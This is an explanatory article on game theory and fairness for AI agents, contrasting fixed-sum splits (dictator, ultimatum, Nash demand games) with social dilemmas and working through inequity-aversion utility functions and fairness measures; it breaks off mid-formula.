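# Fairness when AI agents split a fixed resource, compared with social dilemmas

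## The games and the terms

Agents that share a resource sometimes divide a fixed amount, and sometimes their own actions determine how much there is to share. Economists, psychologists and philosophers study both situations using small games with exact rules, and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers now have software agents play the same games. Two examples introduce most of the terms.

Suppose two programs, A and B, run on one machine and divide 10 units of computing time between them. If A gets 6 units, B gets 4. The shares always add up to 10, so each extra unit for A means one less for B. This is a *fixed-sum split*, which many authors call constant-sum.

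In the *prisoner's dilemma* the two agents do not divide anything. Each chooses to cooperate or to defect, and neither knows the other's choice when it makes its own. The New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's dilemma* gives these payoffs, with A's first in each cell:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The agents receive a total of 6 if both cooperate, 5 if only one does and 2 if neither does. The game is the standard example of a *social dilemma*, in which each agent gains by defecting, but all are better off if all cooperate than if all defect.

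Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation usually get the credit for discovering the prisoner's dilemma. In early 1950 they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The prison story came from Albert Tucker, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). In it, a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers to free either one who confesses while the other stays silent. In the entry's second story, Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and each may keep their cap or give it away. Each does better by keeping, whatever the other does, yet both prefer a swap to no swap. The swap makes both better off without adding any caps, because each cap goes to the person who values it more.

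### Payoffs, strategies and outcomes

A *payoff* is a number that represents how a player rates an outcome. The outcome may be a sum of money, winning, or feeling guilty, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*. Giving A a payoff of 6 for 6 units of computing time assumes that A values each unit of its own time equally and doesn't care what B gets. Such a player is purely selfish, and the predictions below assume that all players are.

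A *strategy* is a plan that specifies what a player will do in every situation that could arise in the game. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a strategy is either "cooperate" or "defect". When players move in turn, a strategy may have to cover more situations. If A proposes a split of the computing time and B must answer, B's strategy needs an answer to every proposal A could make, including those A never makes.

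Two strategies form a *Nash equilibrium* if each is a best response to the other, meaning that neither player could gain by changing its strategy alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) defines it this way for any number of players. In the prisoner's dilemma, if B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A does better by defecting in either case, and the same holds for B, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium.

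An outcome is *Pareto efficient* if no change could make one agent better off without making another worse off. Mutual defection is not Pareto efficient, because both agents would get 3 instead of 1 if both cooperated. The other three outcomes are Pareto efficient, even the one in which A gets 5 and B gets 0, because every alternative that helps B leaves A with less.

The *collective return* is the sum of all agents' payoffs. It is 10 for the computing time, and 6, 5 or 2 in the prisoner's dilemma, depending on the outcome. The sum is meaningful only if a unit for A counts the same as a unit for B. The argument for defection does not need this assumption, because it relies only on each player's own ranking of the four outcomes. Mutual cooperation does not give the largest sum in every prisoner's dilemma. If the payoff for defecting alone rises from 5 to 7, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma,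 but the pair gets 7 in total when one exploits the other and only 6 when both cooperate. Some definitions exclude such cases by requiring the payoff for mutual cooperation to be at least the average of the lone defector's and the lone cooperator's payoffs. Payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 meet this condition, since mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and the average is 2.5.

When agents have to agree on a split, the *disagreement point* is what each of them gets if they fail to agree. If A and B cannot settle who gets which of the 10 units, the machine may stand idle, and the disagreement point is 0 for each. If A also has a slow machine of its own, worth 3 units, the disagreement point is 3 for A and 0 for B. The disagreement point can also be negative. In an example in *Game Theory and Ethics*, two people claim one bottle of wine, and if their claims clash they fight, with a payoff of −1 each.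 All these cases are called *fixed-sum bargaining*, in which the agents must agree on a fixed-sum split and lose some or all of the total if they fail.

### Five games and what selfish players would do

Game theory predicts that both players will defect in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. If they know that the game ends after a hundred rounds, they can reason backwards from the last one. Both will defect in that round, so nothing they do in the round before can earn cooperation later, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If they never know which round is the last, and care enough about later rounds, cooperation can be part of an equilibrium. The mathematician John Nash made this point in comments on Flood and Dresher's draft. He described a strategy, now called GRIM, in which a player cooperates until the other defects and then defects in every later round.

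The *public goods game* extends the conflict to a group. Each player starts with an endowment and either keeps it or puts it into a common pool; the experimenter multiplies the pool by some factor and shares it out evenly among all players, whether they contributed or not. Take four players with 10 units each and a multiplier of 2. A player who contributes alone turns 10 units into 20, of which 5 come back. It ends with 5, the other three end with 15 each, and the group has 50 units instead of 40. If all four contribute, each ends with 20, but any one of them could have had 25 by holding back. Selfish players therefore contribute nothing and stay at 10 each. The game has this shape whenever the multiplier is greater than 1, so that contributions raise the total, and smaller than the number of players, so that each contribution costs the giver more than it brings back. (The Stanford Encyclopedia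 of Philosophy's entry on the prisoner's dilemma gives other bounds, 2 and the number of players times the endowment, which do not follow from the rules it states.)

A common pasture is closer to these two games than to the computing time, although it looks like a fixed resource that users have to divide. In the scenario Garrett Hardin made famous in 1968, each herdsman keeps the income from an extra cow, while all the herdsmen bear the damage to the grass. The pasture's yield therefore depends on how many cattle they put out.

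In the *dictator game*, one player, the dictator, receives a sum, say 10 dollars, and decides how much of it to give to another player. The recipient has no move, so a selfish dictator keeps all 10 dollars.

The *ultimatum game* adds a veto. A proposer offers part of the 10 dollars to a responder. If the responder accepts, they split the money as proposed; if the responder rejects, both get nothing. A selfish responder accepts even a cent because it is better than nothing, so a selfish proposer who foresees this offers a cent.

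This prediction depends on which equilibria we allow. Suppose the responder's strategy is to reject anything under 4 dollars. The proposer's best response is to offer exactly 4, and these two strategies also form a Nash equilibrium. But this equilibrium relies on a threat that a selfish responder would not carry out, because a responder who rejects an offer of 1 dollar gives up that dollar. Game theorists therefore use *subgame perfect equilibrium*, which requires each strategy to remain a best response from every point in the game onwards. In that equilibrium the proposer gets almost everything, though people often play quite differently.

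Experimenters also vary whether the responder knows how much money the proposer has. Some versions pay the responder a sum after a rejection, which changes the disagreement point. For example, a selfish responder who would get 2 dollars by rejecting turns down an offer of 1 dollar.

In the *Nash demand game*, two players simultaneously name the share they want. If the demands fit within the total, each player gets what it demanded, and neither gets the remainder. If the demands exceed the total, both get their disagreement payoffs. The game is named after Nash's work on bargaining. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1950) proposed to derive the outcome of a negotiation in two ways, from axioms that a solution should satisfy and from a model of the negotiation as a non-cooperative game, in which players cannot make binding agreements.

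Self-interest alone does not determine the outcome, because this game has many Nash equilibria. With 10 units at stake and a disagreement point of 0, demands of 5 and 5 form an equilibrium, and so do 7 and 3, or 9 and 1. In each case, a player who asks for more gets nothing, and a player who asks for less gets less. Both players demanding all 10 and receiving nothing is also an equilibrium, because neither can gain by lowering its demand alone. It stops being one if conflicting demands leave the players worse off than getting nothing, as in the wine example, where a player facing a claim to the whole bottle does better to claim none of it than to fight.

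Research on economic games commonly separates social dilemmas from bargaining games. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice and Empirical Moral Psychology* describes social dilemmas as games that typically set short-term self-interest against a group's long-term interests, and bargaining games as ones in which two players typically distribute a specific payoff. It counts the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game as social dilemmas, and the ultimatum and dictator games as bargaining games. The Nash demand game is also a bargaining game. The dictator game is bargaining only in a loose sense, since the recipient has nothing to agree to. More strictly, it is a fixed-sum split, while the ultimatum and Nash demand games are fixed-sum bargaining. These categories are based on descriptions of the games, but a formal test on the sum of the payoffs can make them exact.

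| Game | What each player decides | Can the total change? |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Both choose to cooperate or defect | Yes, with every choice |
| Public goods game | Each keeps or contributes an endowment | Yes, each contribution raises it |
| Dictator game | The dictator sets the split; the recipient decides nothing | No |
| Ultimatum game | The proposer offers a split; the responder accepts or rejects | Only if the responder rejects |
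| Nash demand game | Both name a share at the same moment | Only if the demands exceed the total or leave part of it unclaimed |

### Two kinds of AI agent

Software can be a player in these games because game theory can define preferences by behaviour alone. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson redefined utility, the quantity that payoffs measure, as whatever an agent's behaviour consistently tends to make more probable, so that it no longer referred to feelings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, many theorists keep to this definition because they want the theory to cover any kind of agent, including people, bees and firms. In this sense, an agent makes a choice when it takes one action while another is available, even if it doesn't deliberate.

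A *reinforcement-learning agent* is a program that learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. In a game, the designer can specify a selfish preference in advance by setting the reward equal to the agent's own payoff. But if training stops early or goes wrong, the agent's choices can reveal a different preference from the one in the reward.

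A *language model* is an AI system that developers train on text to predict how a text continues, and usually train further to follow instructions. To have it play a game, an experimenter describes the game in words and reads the model's reply as a move, so the payoffs reach the model only through that description. The model has a preference in Samuelson's sense if its choices consistently favour some outcomes over many runs, allowing for some noise, and only trials can establish that. If a model demands 7 units under one wording of the rules and 5 under another with the same payoffs, a single ranking of the payoffs does not describe its behaviour, and a researcher has to report the preference together with the wording that produced it.

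## What changes when the total is fixed

Research on learning agents usually defines a two-player social dilemma by four inequalities, with a letter for each possible payoff. Both get R (the reward) if both cooperate and P (the punishment) if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T (the temptation) and the cooperator gets S (the sucker's payoff). In the prisoner's dilemma above, T is 5, R is 3, P is 1 and S is 0. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, count a game as a social dilemma if it meets all four conditions in this table:

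| Condition | Meaning | Prisoner's dilemma | Split of 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| R > P | Both cooperating beats both defecting | 3 > 1 | Fails: 5 = 5 |
| R > S | Both cooperating beats cooperating alone | 3 > 0 | 5 > 3 |
| 2R > T + S | The pair gets more if both cooperate than if only one does | 6 > 5 | Fails: 10 = 10 |
| T > R or P > S | A player gains by defecting against a cooperator (greed) or against a defector (fear) | 5 > 3 and 1 > 0 | 7 > 5 and 5 > 3 |

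The last column comes from a game in which programs A and B share their 10 units of computing time. Each sends the machine either a normal request or one marked urgent. If both send the same kind, each gets 5 units. If only one marks its request urgent, it gets 7 and the other gets 3. Calling the normal request "cooperation" gives T = 7, R = 5, P = 5 and S = 3. Each program gets 2 more units by marking its request urgent, whatever the other does. So both do it, and each ends with 5 units, the same as if neither had. The pair's total is 10 units whichever requests they send.

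A symmetric fixed-sum game fails two of the four conditions whatever its payoffs. If the payoffs always add up to the same total, then 2R, 2P and T + S all equal that total, so R = P and 2R = T + S.

The result also holds when the game is not symmetric. For games in which the two players' payoffs differ, *Fairness over Equality* (2026) requires that each agent prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. This is impossible with a fixed total, because whatever one agent gains by moving from one outcome to the other, the other agent loses. The same argument applies to larger groups. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) requires that all agents do better under mutual cooperation, which is impossible unless the total rises.

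Their definition also requires that each agent's cooperation raise the group's welfare, whatever the others do. They measure welfare by the sum of payoffs and point out that different games would qualify under other measures. For example, if welfare means the payoff of the worst-off player, the prisoner's dilemma no longer qualifies, since cooperating with a defector lowers the smallest payoff from 1 to 0. But a fixed-sum game can't qualify under any measure of welfare, because the condition that everyone prefer mutual cooperation depends on the players' own payoffs.

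### Consequences of a constant total

When agents hand out all of a fixed total, every split is Pareto efficient, including the one that gives A all 10 units, because B can gain a unit only if A loses one. Efficiency therefore rules out none of these splits, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma it rules out mutual defection. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that Pareto efficiency guarantees nothing about the total or its distribution. In its example, the efficient outcomes range from payoffs of 7 and 2, through 6 and 6, to 2 and 7. Those outcomes can still be ranked by their sums, since 6 and 6 add up to 12 and 7 and 2 add up to 9, but 7/3 and 5/5 splits of a fixed total both add up to 10.

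"Cooperation" also loses its natural meaning. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) arranges games on a scale from pure common interest, where a gain for one agent always comes with a gain for the others, to pure conflict, where it always comes with a loss for them. Most games lie in between, and only pure conflict makes cooperation impossible. A fixed-sum split between two agents is pure conflict. If we subtract 5 from each agent's share of the computing time, the payoffs add up to zero, which is how *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) describes adversarial settings. We could still call the 5/5 split cooperative, but that would be a judgment about fairness that doesn't follow from the payoffs. Someone who thinks A's job is more important could equally call a 7/3 split cooperative.

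The term "cooperation" applies again when there are three agents, because two of them can cooperate against the third. Suppose A, B and C divide 12 units by majority vote. An equal split would give each of them 4, but A and B can agree to take 6 each and leave C with nothing, while the group's total stays at 12.

The most important consequence for training is that every split gives the same collective return. If a reinforcement-learning agent's reward is the collective return, then 10/0, 7/3 and 5/5 all give a reward of 10, so the split it learns depends on its initial settings and on chance.

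*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) includes three small games that differ in whether one agent's choice changes the total. Two agents are in separate rooms and earn 1 for each apple they collect. In *Give apples*, the left agent can press a button that adds apples to the right room without giving up any reward, which raises the collective return. In *Take apples*, the right agent can press a button that removes the left agent's remaining apples, which lowers the collective return. In *Dictate apples*, all the apples start on the left, and the left agent can press a button that moves those it has not yet eaten to the right. The two agents collect the same total number of apples whether or not it presses the button.

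### An agent that values the other's payoff

A designer might try to get fair behaviour by making an agent directly value the other agent's payoff. The agent would maximise its own payoff plus the other's multiplied by a weight w. With w = 0 the agent is selfish, and with w = 1 it values a unit for the other as much as a unit for itself.

In the prisoner's dilemma, if the other player cooperates, the agent values cooperation at 3 + 3w and defection at 5, so the two are equally good at w = 2/3 and cooperation is better above that. If the other player defects, cooperation is worth 5w and defection 1 + w, so cooperation is at least as good once w reaches 1/4. Cooperation is therefore a dominant strategy from w = 2/3 upwards, meaning that it is at least as good as defection whatever the other player does. Between 1/4 and 2/3, the agent defects against a cooperator but cooperates with a defector.

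Now let the same agent divide 10 units, keeping x and giving away 10 − x. It values the split at

x + w(10 − x) = 10w + (1 − w)x.

When w is below 1, the value rises with x, so the agent keeps everything. When w is exactly 1, the agent is indifferent among all splits, and when w is above 1, it gives everything away.

Suppose an agent gives its own payoff a weight of 1 and the other player's a weight of w = 0.9. In the prisoner's dilemma, it values cooperating with a cooperator at 5.7 and exploiting one at 5. Against a defector, it values cooperating at 4.5 and defecting at 1.9. So it always cooperates, and an observer would call it generous. With 10 units to divide, it values keeping everything at 10, an even split at 9.5 and giving everything away at 9. So it keeps everything, and an observer would call it selfish, although its preferences are the same in both games.

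When the total is fixed, an agent gives up one unit for each unit another gains, a ratio of 1. In the social dilemmas, it gives up less. An agent that cooperates with a cooperator gives up 2 and the other gains 3, a ratio of 2/3. With a defector, it gives up 1 and the other gains 4, a ratio of 1/4. In the four-player public goods game above, an agent that contributes everything gives up 5 and the other three gain 15 between them, a ratio of 1/3. In each case, the agent gives whenever w exceeds the ratio.

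This limits what a researcher can infer from one game about another. An agent of this type that cooperates with a cooperator has a w of at least 2/3, and one that keeps the whole of a fixed sum has a w of at most 1, so an agent with a w from 2/3 to 1 can do both. An agent that reliably chooses 5/5 is harder to explain, because an even split is never the single best choice at any w. Such an agent must have a different kind of preference, such as inequity aversion, or follow a rule.

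Adding the collective return to each agent's payoff doesn't help either. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) gives every player its own payoff plus a fraction α of the sum of all payoffs. A game's selfishness level is the smallest α at which some outcome with the largest possible sum becomes a Nash equilibrium. For two players, α has the same effect as a w of α/(1 + α), so the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 has a selfishness level of 2. In the division of 10 units, the extra term adds 10α to every outcome, so the agent ranks the outcomes the same way however large α is.

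Under Apt and Schäfer's definition, any constant-sum game with a Nash equilibrium has a selfishness level of 0, because the selfish outcome already has the largest possible sum. A dictator game in which one player keeps everything therefore gets the same score as a game with no conflict between individual and group. A designer would be wrong to take the 0 to mean that selfish agents will treat each other well.

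Transferring actual payoffs, unlike giving an agent a w, can make the final split more equal even when the agent still wants to take everything. Willis and colleagues let agents sign a binding contract under which each keeps a proportion of whatever it earns and passes on the rest. In the prisoner's dilemma above, defection becomes tempting again if each keeps more than 3/5. Under the same 3/5 contract, an agent dividing 10 units still wants to take all of them, because it keeps 0.6 of each unit it takes and would receive only 0.4 of each unit it left. It then has to hand over 4, so the final split is 6/4.

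### Measures that register a split

Every split has the same sum, so a researcher needs another measure to distinguish a 7/3 split from a 5/5 split. Three are common, and all are easy to compute by hand.

The *smallest share* is the payoff of the worst-off agent, which is 3 for a 7/3 split and 5 for a 5/5 split. The *Gini coefficient* adds up the differences in payoff between all pairs of agents, counting each pair once, and divides by the number of agents times the total. This gives 4/20, or 0.2, for 7/3 and 0 for 5/5. *Jain's index*, which comes from research on computer networks, divides the square of the total by the number of agents times the sum of the squared payoffs. This gives 100/116, or about 0.86, for 7/3 and 100/100, or 1, for 5/5. More inequality raises the Gini coefficient and lowers Jain's index. Another measure is the product of the payoffs, which *Reinforcement Learning*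 uses to define a fair outcome.

| Measure | 10/0 | 7/3 | 5/5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Smallest share | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Jain's index | 0.5 | 0.86 | 1 |
| Product | 0 | 21 | 25 |

With two agents and a fixed total, every measure except the sum ranks the splits in the same order, so the choice among them hardly matters for reporting results. With three agents, the choice can matter. Splits of 6/3/3 and 5/5/2 have the same Gini coefficient, about 0.17, and the same Jain's index, about 0.89, but the smallest share is 3 in the first and 2 in the second.

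Inequality measures show how a total is divided but not how large it is, which is the reverse of the sum. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection gives each player 1 and mutual cooperation gives each 3, yet both outcomes have a Gini coefficient of 0 and a Jain's index of 1. A study of social dilemmas that reported only equality would therefore miss the loss from mutual defection. Hughes and colleagues report the collective return alongside an equality score (1 minus the Gini coefficient) and other figures because, they argue, no single number can adequately track a group with mixed incentives. The Gini coefficient and Jain's index are also undefined when bargaining fails and both agents get 0, since both require dividing zero by zero.

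Each of these numbers is the same whether A gets 7 and B gets 3 or the reverse, even if A has a better claim to the resource. Anyone who uses them to measure fairness is therefore assuming that equal shares are the right standard.

*Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources* (2011) observes that research on multi-agent systems usually takes the sum for granted as the measure of welfare. An alternative it discusses is egalitarian welfare, which depends on the weakest member of the group. For software agents, it treats the choice between such measures as a technical design decision. When the total is fixed, every split has the same sum, so a designer who chooses the sum as the measure still has not decided how to divide the resource.

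### Where the class ends

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* considers pure conflict rare, both among possible games and in the real world. It cites a classification of 144 games, each with two players and two strategies, that differ in how the players rank the outcomes. The overwhelming majority involve some common interest. Many resource splits that look fixed-sum will therefore turn out to involve some common interest too.

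When agents value goods differently, the total value can depend on who gets what, even if the goods themselves are fixed. Suppose A values a processor at 8 and a block of memory at 2, while B values them at 3 and 7. If A gets the processor and B gets the memory, the total value is 15. If they get the opposite items, the total is 5, and both would gain by swapping.

The sum now favours some splits over others, but not necessarily the fair ones. *Egalitarian Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods* (2024) points out that the sum is largest when each item goes to whoever values it most, which may leave an agent with nothing. If A values each of two items at 6 and B values each at 5, giving both to A yields 12, while giving one to each yields 11. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) gives the harsher example of a strict maximiser of total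 welfare, who might conclude that a healthy person should donate a kidney to a stranger because the stranger gains more than the donor loses.

**Diminishing value of money.** The tenth dollar is usually worth less to a person than the first, so the total benefit can vary with the split even when the amount of money is fixed. If each player's benefit is the natural logarithm of the dollars they receive, the benefits add up to about 3.04 for a 7/3 split and 3.22 for a 5/5 split, which is the highest possible total for ten dollars.

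The agent with weight w also stops making all-or-nothing choices. If it maximises log x + w log(10 − x), it does best by keeping 10/(1 + w). With w = 0.9 it keeps about 5.3 units and gives away 4.7, where before it kept all 10. Xu and colleagues also use logarithms of payoffs with a weight on the other's, but as a fairness objective for agents rather than a description of how people value money. The earlier result therefore holds for agents whose reward counts every unit equally, which a designer can arrange. It does not necessarily apply to people, whose generous splits may reflect both a moderate w and a diminishing value of money.

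*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared stock, such as a forest, that regrows between rounds but that overuse can deplete. With four agents, the stock starts at 16 units. If every agent shows restraint and takes 2 units in the first round, the remaining 8 grow back to 16, but if every agent is greedy and takes 4, nothing is left to regrow. Over 20 rounds, the group gets 160 units with constant restraint and 16 with none. As with the common pasture, the amount available is fixed only in the first round, and after that it depends on how much the agents leave.

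Congestion can do similar damage even when there is no stock to deplete. The paper describes many AI assistants sharing an interface to a service that limits how fast it answers requests. If too many assistants send requests aggressively, all of them wait longer. Flooding a job queue has a similar effect. So the 10 units of computing time that A and B divide are a fixed sum only if their requests don't slow the machine down.

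A rejection in the ultimatum game cuts the total from 10 dollars to 0, so one could object that the distinction between splitting a fixed resource and a social dilemma doesn't hold.

### Is ultimatum bargaining a dilemma after all?

The objection is that rejecting an offer wastes the money. Almost any agreement would have left both players better off, so bargaining looks like another case in which self-interested behaviour leaves everybody worse off.

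Rejecting an offer wastes the full 10 dollars, so a responder trained on the collective return learns to accept offers. But the collective return is 10 dollars however the money is split. The responder therefore learns to accept one cent as readily as 5 dollars, and a proposer trained the same way has no reason to offer one rather than the other.

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) make the same distinction in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. The social dilemmas that researchers usually give to learning agents have a single cooperative outcome that all agents can accept. A *bargaining problem* has several Pareto-efficient equilibria, and the agents disagree about which is best. In one of their examples, Bach or Stravinsky, two players get 3 and 2 if both choose Bach, 2 and 3 if both choose Stravinsky, and nothing if their choices differ. The payoffs from either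 agreement add up to 5, so this is fixed-sum bargaining with only two possible splits. Neither player can gain from a mismatch, so neither is tempted to defect, but their shared interest in matching doesn't favour either composer.

We can also test the objection against the four inequalities. Consider a Nash demand game in which each player can demand only 3 or 7 of the 10 units, and both get nothing if their demands total more than 10. If demanding 3 counts as cooperation, then T = 7, R = 3, S = 3 and P = 0. A player who cooperates gets 3 whatever the other does, and mutual cooperation leaves 4 units unclaimed. If the possible demands are 5 and 7, R is 5 and the other three payoffs are 0, so neither player gains by asking for more. Other pairs of demands fail to meet the inequalities for the same reasons. If the smaller and larger demands total 10 or less, a player who makes the smaller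 one gets the same amount either way, so R = S. If they total more than 10, a player who makes the larger one gets nothing.

Some situations contain both problems. Stastny and colleagues built a game in which two agents collect coins on a grid. They can collect one type of coin only by stepping on it together, but each is tempted by coins it can take alone. Always taking the joint coins gives the largest total but benefits one agent more than the other. Agents in this game can fail by grabbing coins for themselves, as in a social dilemma. They can also fail because one thinks they should maximize the total, while the other expects some solo coins as compensation for its smaller share.

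## Fairness as a term in an agent's utility function

An agent that puts a fixed weight w on the other's payoff never has 5/5 as its single best split of 10 units. To make 5/5 the single best split, a designer needs to give the agent a preference that changes as it goes from being behind to being ahead. The economists Fehr and Schmidt proposed the best-known preference of this kind in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999). It expresses *inequity aversion*, which means that a person dislikes unequal outcomes enough to give up some money to make them more equal.

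### The function and its two parameters

For two players, write x for the agent's own payoff and y for the other's. The agent's utility is

U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0).

The expression max(y − x, 0) equals the gap if the other player has more, and zero otherwise, so at most one of the two penalties applies. The agent loses α units of utility for each unit by which it is behind, and β for each unit by which it is ahead. (The α in Apt and Schäfer's selfishness level is a different quantity.) With α = 1 and β = 0.45, a 7/3 split gives the agent with 7 a utility of 7 − 0.45 × 4 = 5.2, and the agent with 3 a utility of 3 − 1 × 4 = −1. A 5/5 split gives each agent a utility of 5.

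Fehr and Schmidt assume that α is at least as large as β, because people seem to mind being behind more than being ahead. They keep β between 0 and 1, because an agent with β = 1 would throw away a unit just to shrink its lead, which they find implausible. They set no upper limit on α. An agent that is behind will give up one unit if the other then loses at least (1 + α)/α units, which is 2 units for α = 1 and 1.25 for α = 4.

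When the agent is ahead, its utility is (1 − β)x + βy, so it makes the same choices as an agent with w = β/(1 − β). When it is behind, its utility is (1 + α)x − αy, so the weight on the other's payoff is negative. Because this weight changes sign at equality, 5/5 can be the single best split.

For n players, the function is

Uᵢ = xᵢ − α/(n − 1) · Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − β/(n − 1) · Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0),

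where each sum runs over all the other players j, and α and β may differ from player to player. Dividing by n − 1 turns the sums into averages, so inequality doesn't weigh more just because the group is larger. If three agents split 12 units 6/4/2, the one with 4 is 2 units behind one agent and 2 ahead of the other, and its utility is 4 − α − β. It ignores the gap of 4 between the other two, since it cares only about how its own payoff compares.

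### What the function predicts

**The dictator.** A dictator who keeps x of the 10 units, with x at least 5, is ahead by 2x − 10. Its utility is

x − β(2x − 10) = 10β + (1 − 2β)x.

If β is below 1/2, the dictator's utility rises with x, so it keeps everything. If β is above 1/2, its utility falls with x, so it gives away half. At exactly 1/2, it is indifferent among all splits from 5/5 to 10/0. A dictator never gives away more than half, because keeping less than 5 would leave it with less money and put it behind the recipient.

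**The responder.** A responder offered s units, with s below 5, is behind by 10 − 2s if it accepts. If it rejects, its utility is 0. It accepts if s − α(10 − 2s) is at least 0, which means

s ≥ 10α/(1 + 2α).

The threshold is 2.5 for α = 0.5, 3.33 for α = 1 and 4.44 for α = 4, and it approaches 5 as α grows. The responder accepts every offer of 5 or more, because a responder with β below 1 would never destroy the whole sum to remove its lead.

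A selfish proposer has to allow for this. Fehr and Schmidt assume that 30 percent of people have α = 0, 30 percent have 0.5, 30 percent have 1 and 10 percent have 4. A selfish proposer who knows only these figures does best by offering 3.33, which nine in ten responders accept, for an average gain of 6. Everyone would accept 4.44, but the proposer would keep only 5.56. Six in ten would accept 2.5, for an average gain of 4.5. An offer of a third of the money is therefore consistent with β = 0, and only the dictator game removes the fear of rejection.

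In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent facing a cooperator gets 3 by cooperating. If it defects, it gets 5 but is ahead by 5, so its utility is 5 − 5β. Cooperation is therefore at least as good if β is 0.4 or more. Against a defector, cooperating gives a utility of −5α and defecting gives 1, so the agent defects whatever its parameters. If both agents have a β of at least 0.4, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both Nash equilibria. If only one agent does, mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

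The order of moves can remove this uncertainty. If B moves second, sees A's choice and has β above 0.4, it will match whatever A did. A selfish A then gets 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates.

### One parameter, two games

An agent with β = 0.45 cooperates when it expects the other player to cooperate, because it values cooperation at 3 and defection at 5 − 2.25 = 2.75. When the same agent divides 10 units as a dictator, it keeps everything, because it values an even split at 5, a 7/3 split at 5.2 and keeping everything at 5.5.

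The agent's cooperation shows only that β is at least 0.4. An estimate of 0.6 fits the dilemma equally well, but with that estimate the model predicts that the agent will give away 5 units, and it gives none. The researcher can't reliably predict cooperation from the split either, because an agent that keeps the whole sum has a β of at most 0.5, which may be above or below the 0.4 needed for cooperation.

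The two thresholds differ because the agent gains a different amount per unit of inequality in each game. Defecting against a cooperator gains the agent 2 units and opens a gap of 5, a ratio of 0.4. Taking one more unit of a fixed sum gains 1 and widens the gap by 2, so the ratio is always 0.5. In social dilemma notation, the first ratio is (T − R)/(T − S), which is below 1/2 exactly when 2R is greater than T + S. This is the third of the four conditions that Leibo and colleagues use to define a social dilemma. In every dilemma that meets these conditions, an agent averse enough to inequality to split a fixed sum equally will also return cooperation, but not every agent that returns cooperation will split equally.

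The same pattern holds in larger groups. In a public goods game with n players and a multiplier m, the giver loses 1 − m/n on each unit contributed. Full contribution can be an equilibrium only if every player's β is at least 1 − m/n. With four players and a multiplier of 2, this threshold is 0.5. If the multiplier falls to 1, contributions only redistribute a fixed total, and the threshold rises to 0.75. A dictator dividing a sum among four people, itself included, also needs a β of 0.75 before it will share. With ten people it needs 0.9, so the same agent can share with one recipient but keep everything when there are nine.

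Values chosen for AI agents can be far below these thresholds. Hughes and colleagues trained reinforcement-learning agents with this function in social dilemmas. They report their strongest results for α = 5 and β = 0.05, and a dictator with that β would keep the whole sum.

### Adding up the utilities

The payoffs from any division of 10 units add up to 10, but the sum of the utilities depends on the split. If A is ahead of B by d units, A's utility falls by βd and B's by αd, so the two utilities add up to 10 − (α + β)d. This total is highest when d = 0. With α = 1 and β = 0.45 for both agents, it is 10 for a 5/5 split, 4.2 for 7/3 and −4.5 for 10/0.

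Training agents on the sum of these utilities, instead of the collective return, therefore gives them a reason to divide the resource equally. The result holds for any positive α and β because the function already defines fairness as equal payoffs.

The agents can still be in conflict when their utility functions include fairness. If β is below 1/2, the agent that is ahead still gains from every extra unit while the other loses, so every split remains Pareto efficient in utilities as well as in payoffs. If both agents have β above 1/2, both prefer 5/5 to any unequal split, so 5/5 is the only efficient split.

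The utilities also do not turn the split into a social dilemma. In the game with urgent requests, each program has a utility of 5 whether both or neither mark their requests urgent, so neither would gain if both stopped marking them urgent.

**Groups of inequity-averse agents.** Individual preferences for equality don't guarantee equal shares. Suppose A and B each offer C part of 10 units, C can accept only the higher offer, and the losing bidder gets nothing. If both offer 5, each has an even chance of ending with 5 or 0. If A offers slightly more, it is sure to win and avoids ending up behind both B and C. The same reasoning applies at every higher offer, until C receives all 10. Fehr and Schmidt prove that this happens for any α and β, because neither bidder can create an equal outcome alone. If the winning bidder could cancel the deal and leave everyone with nothing, strongly averse bidders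 might cancel an unequal deal, which would give C a reason to prefer an even one.

The rules matter just as much in the public goods game. In the four-player game with a multiplier of 2, a single player with β below 1/2 is enough to stop everyone from contributing, because the others would earn less than the free rider if they contributed. If players can pay to reduce each other's payoffs, a single player who is averse enough to unequal payoffs can make full contribution an equilibrium, because its threat to punish is credible.

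### Rival models

**Relative share.** In the model of Ockenfels and Bolton (2000), in *ERC*, people care about their own payoff and about their relative standing. An agent compares itself with the group's average and not with each of the other members. A simple function of this kind is

U = x − k(x/total − 1/n)²,

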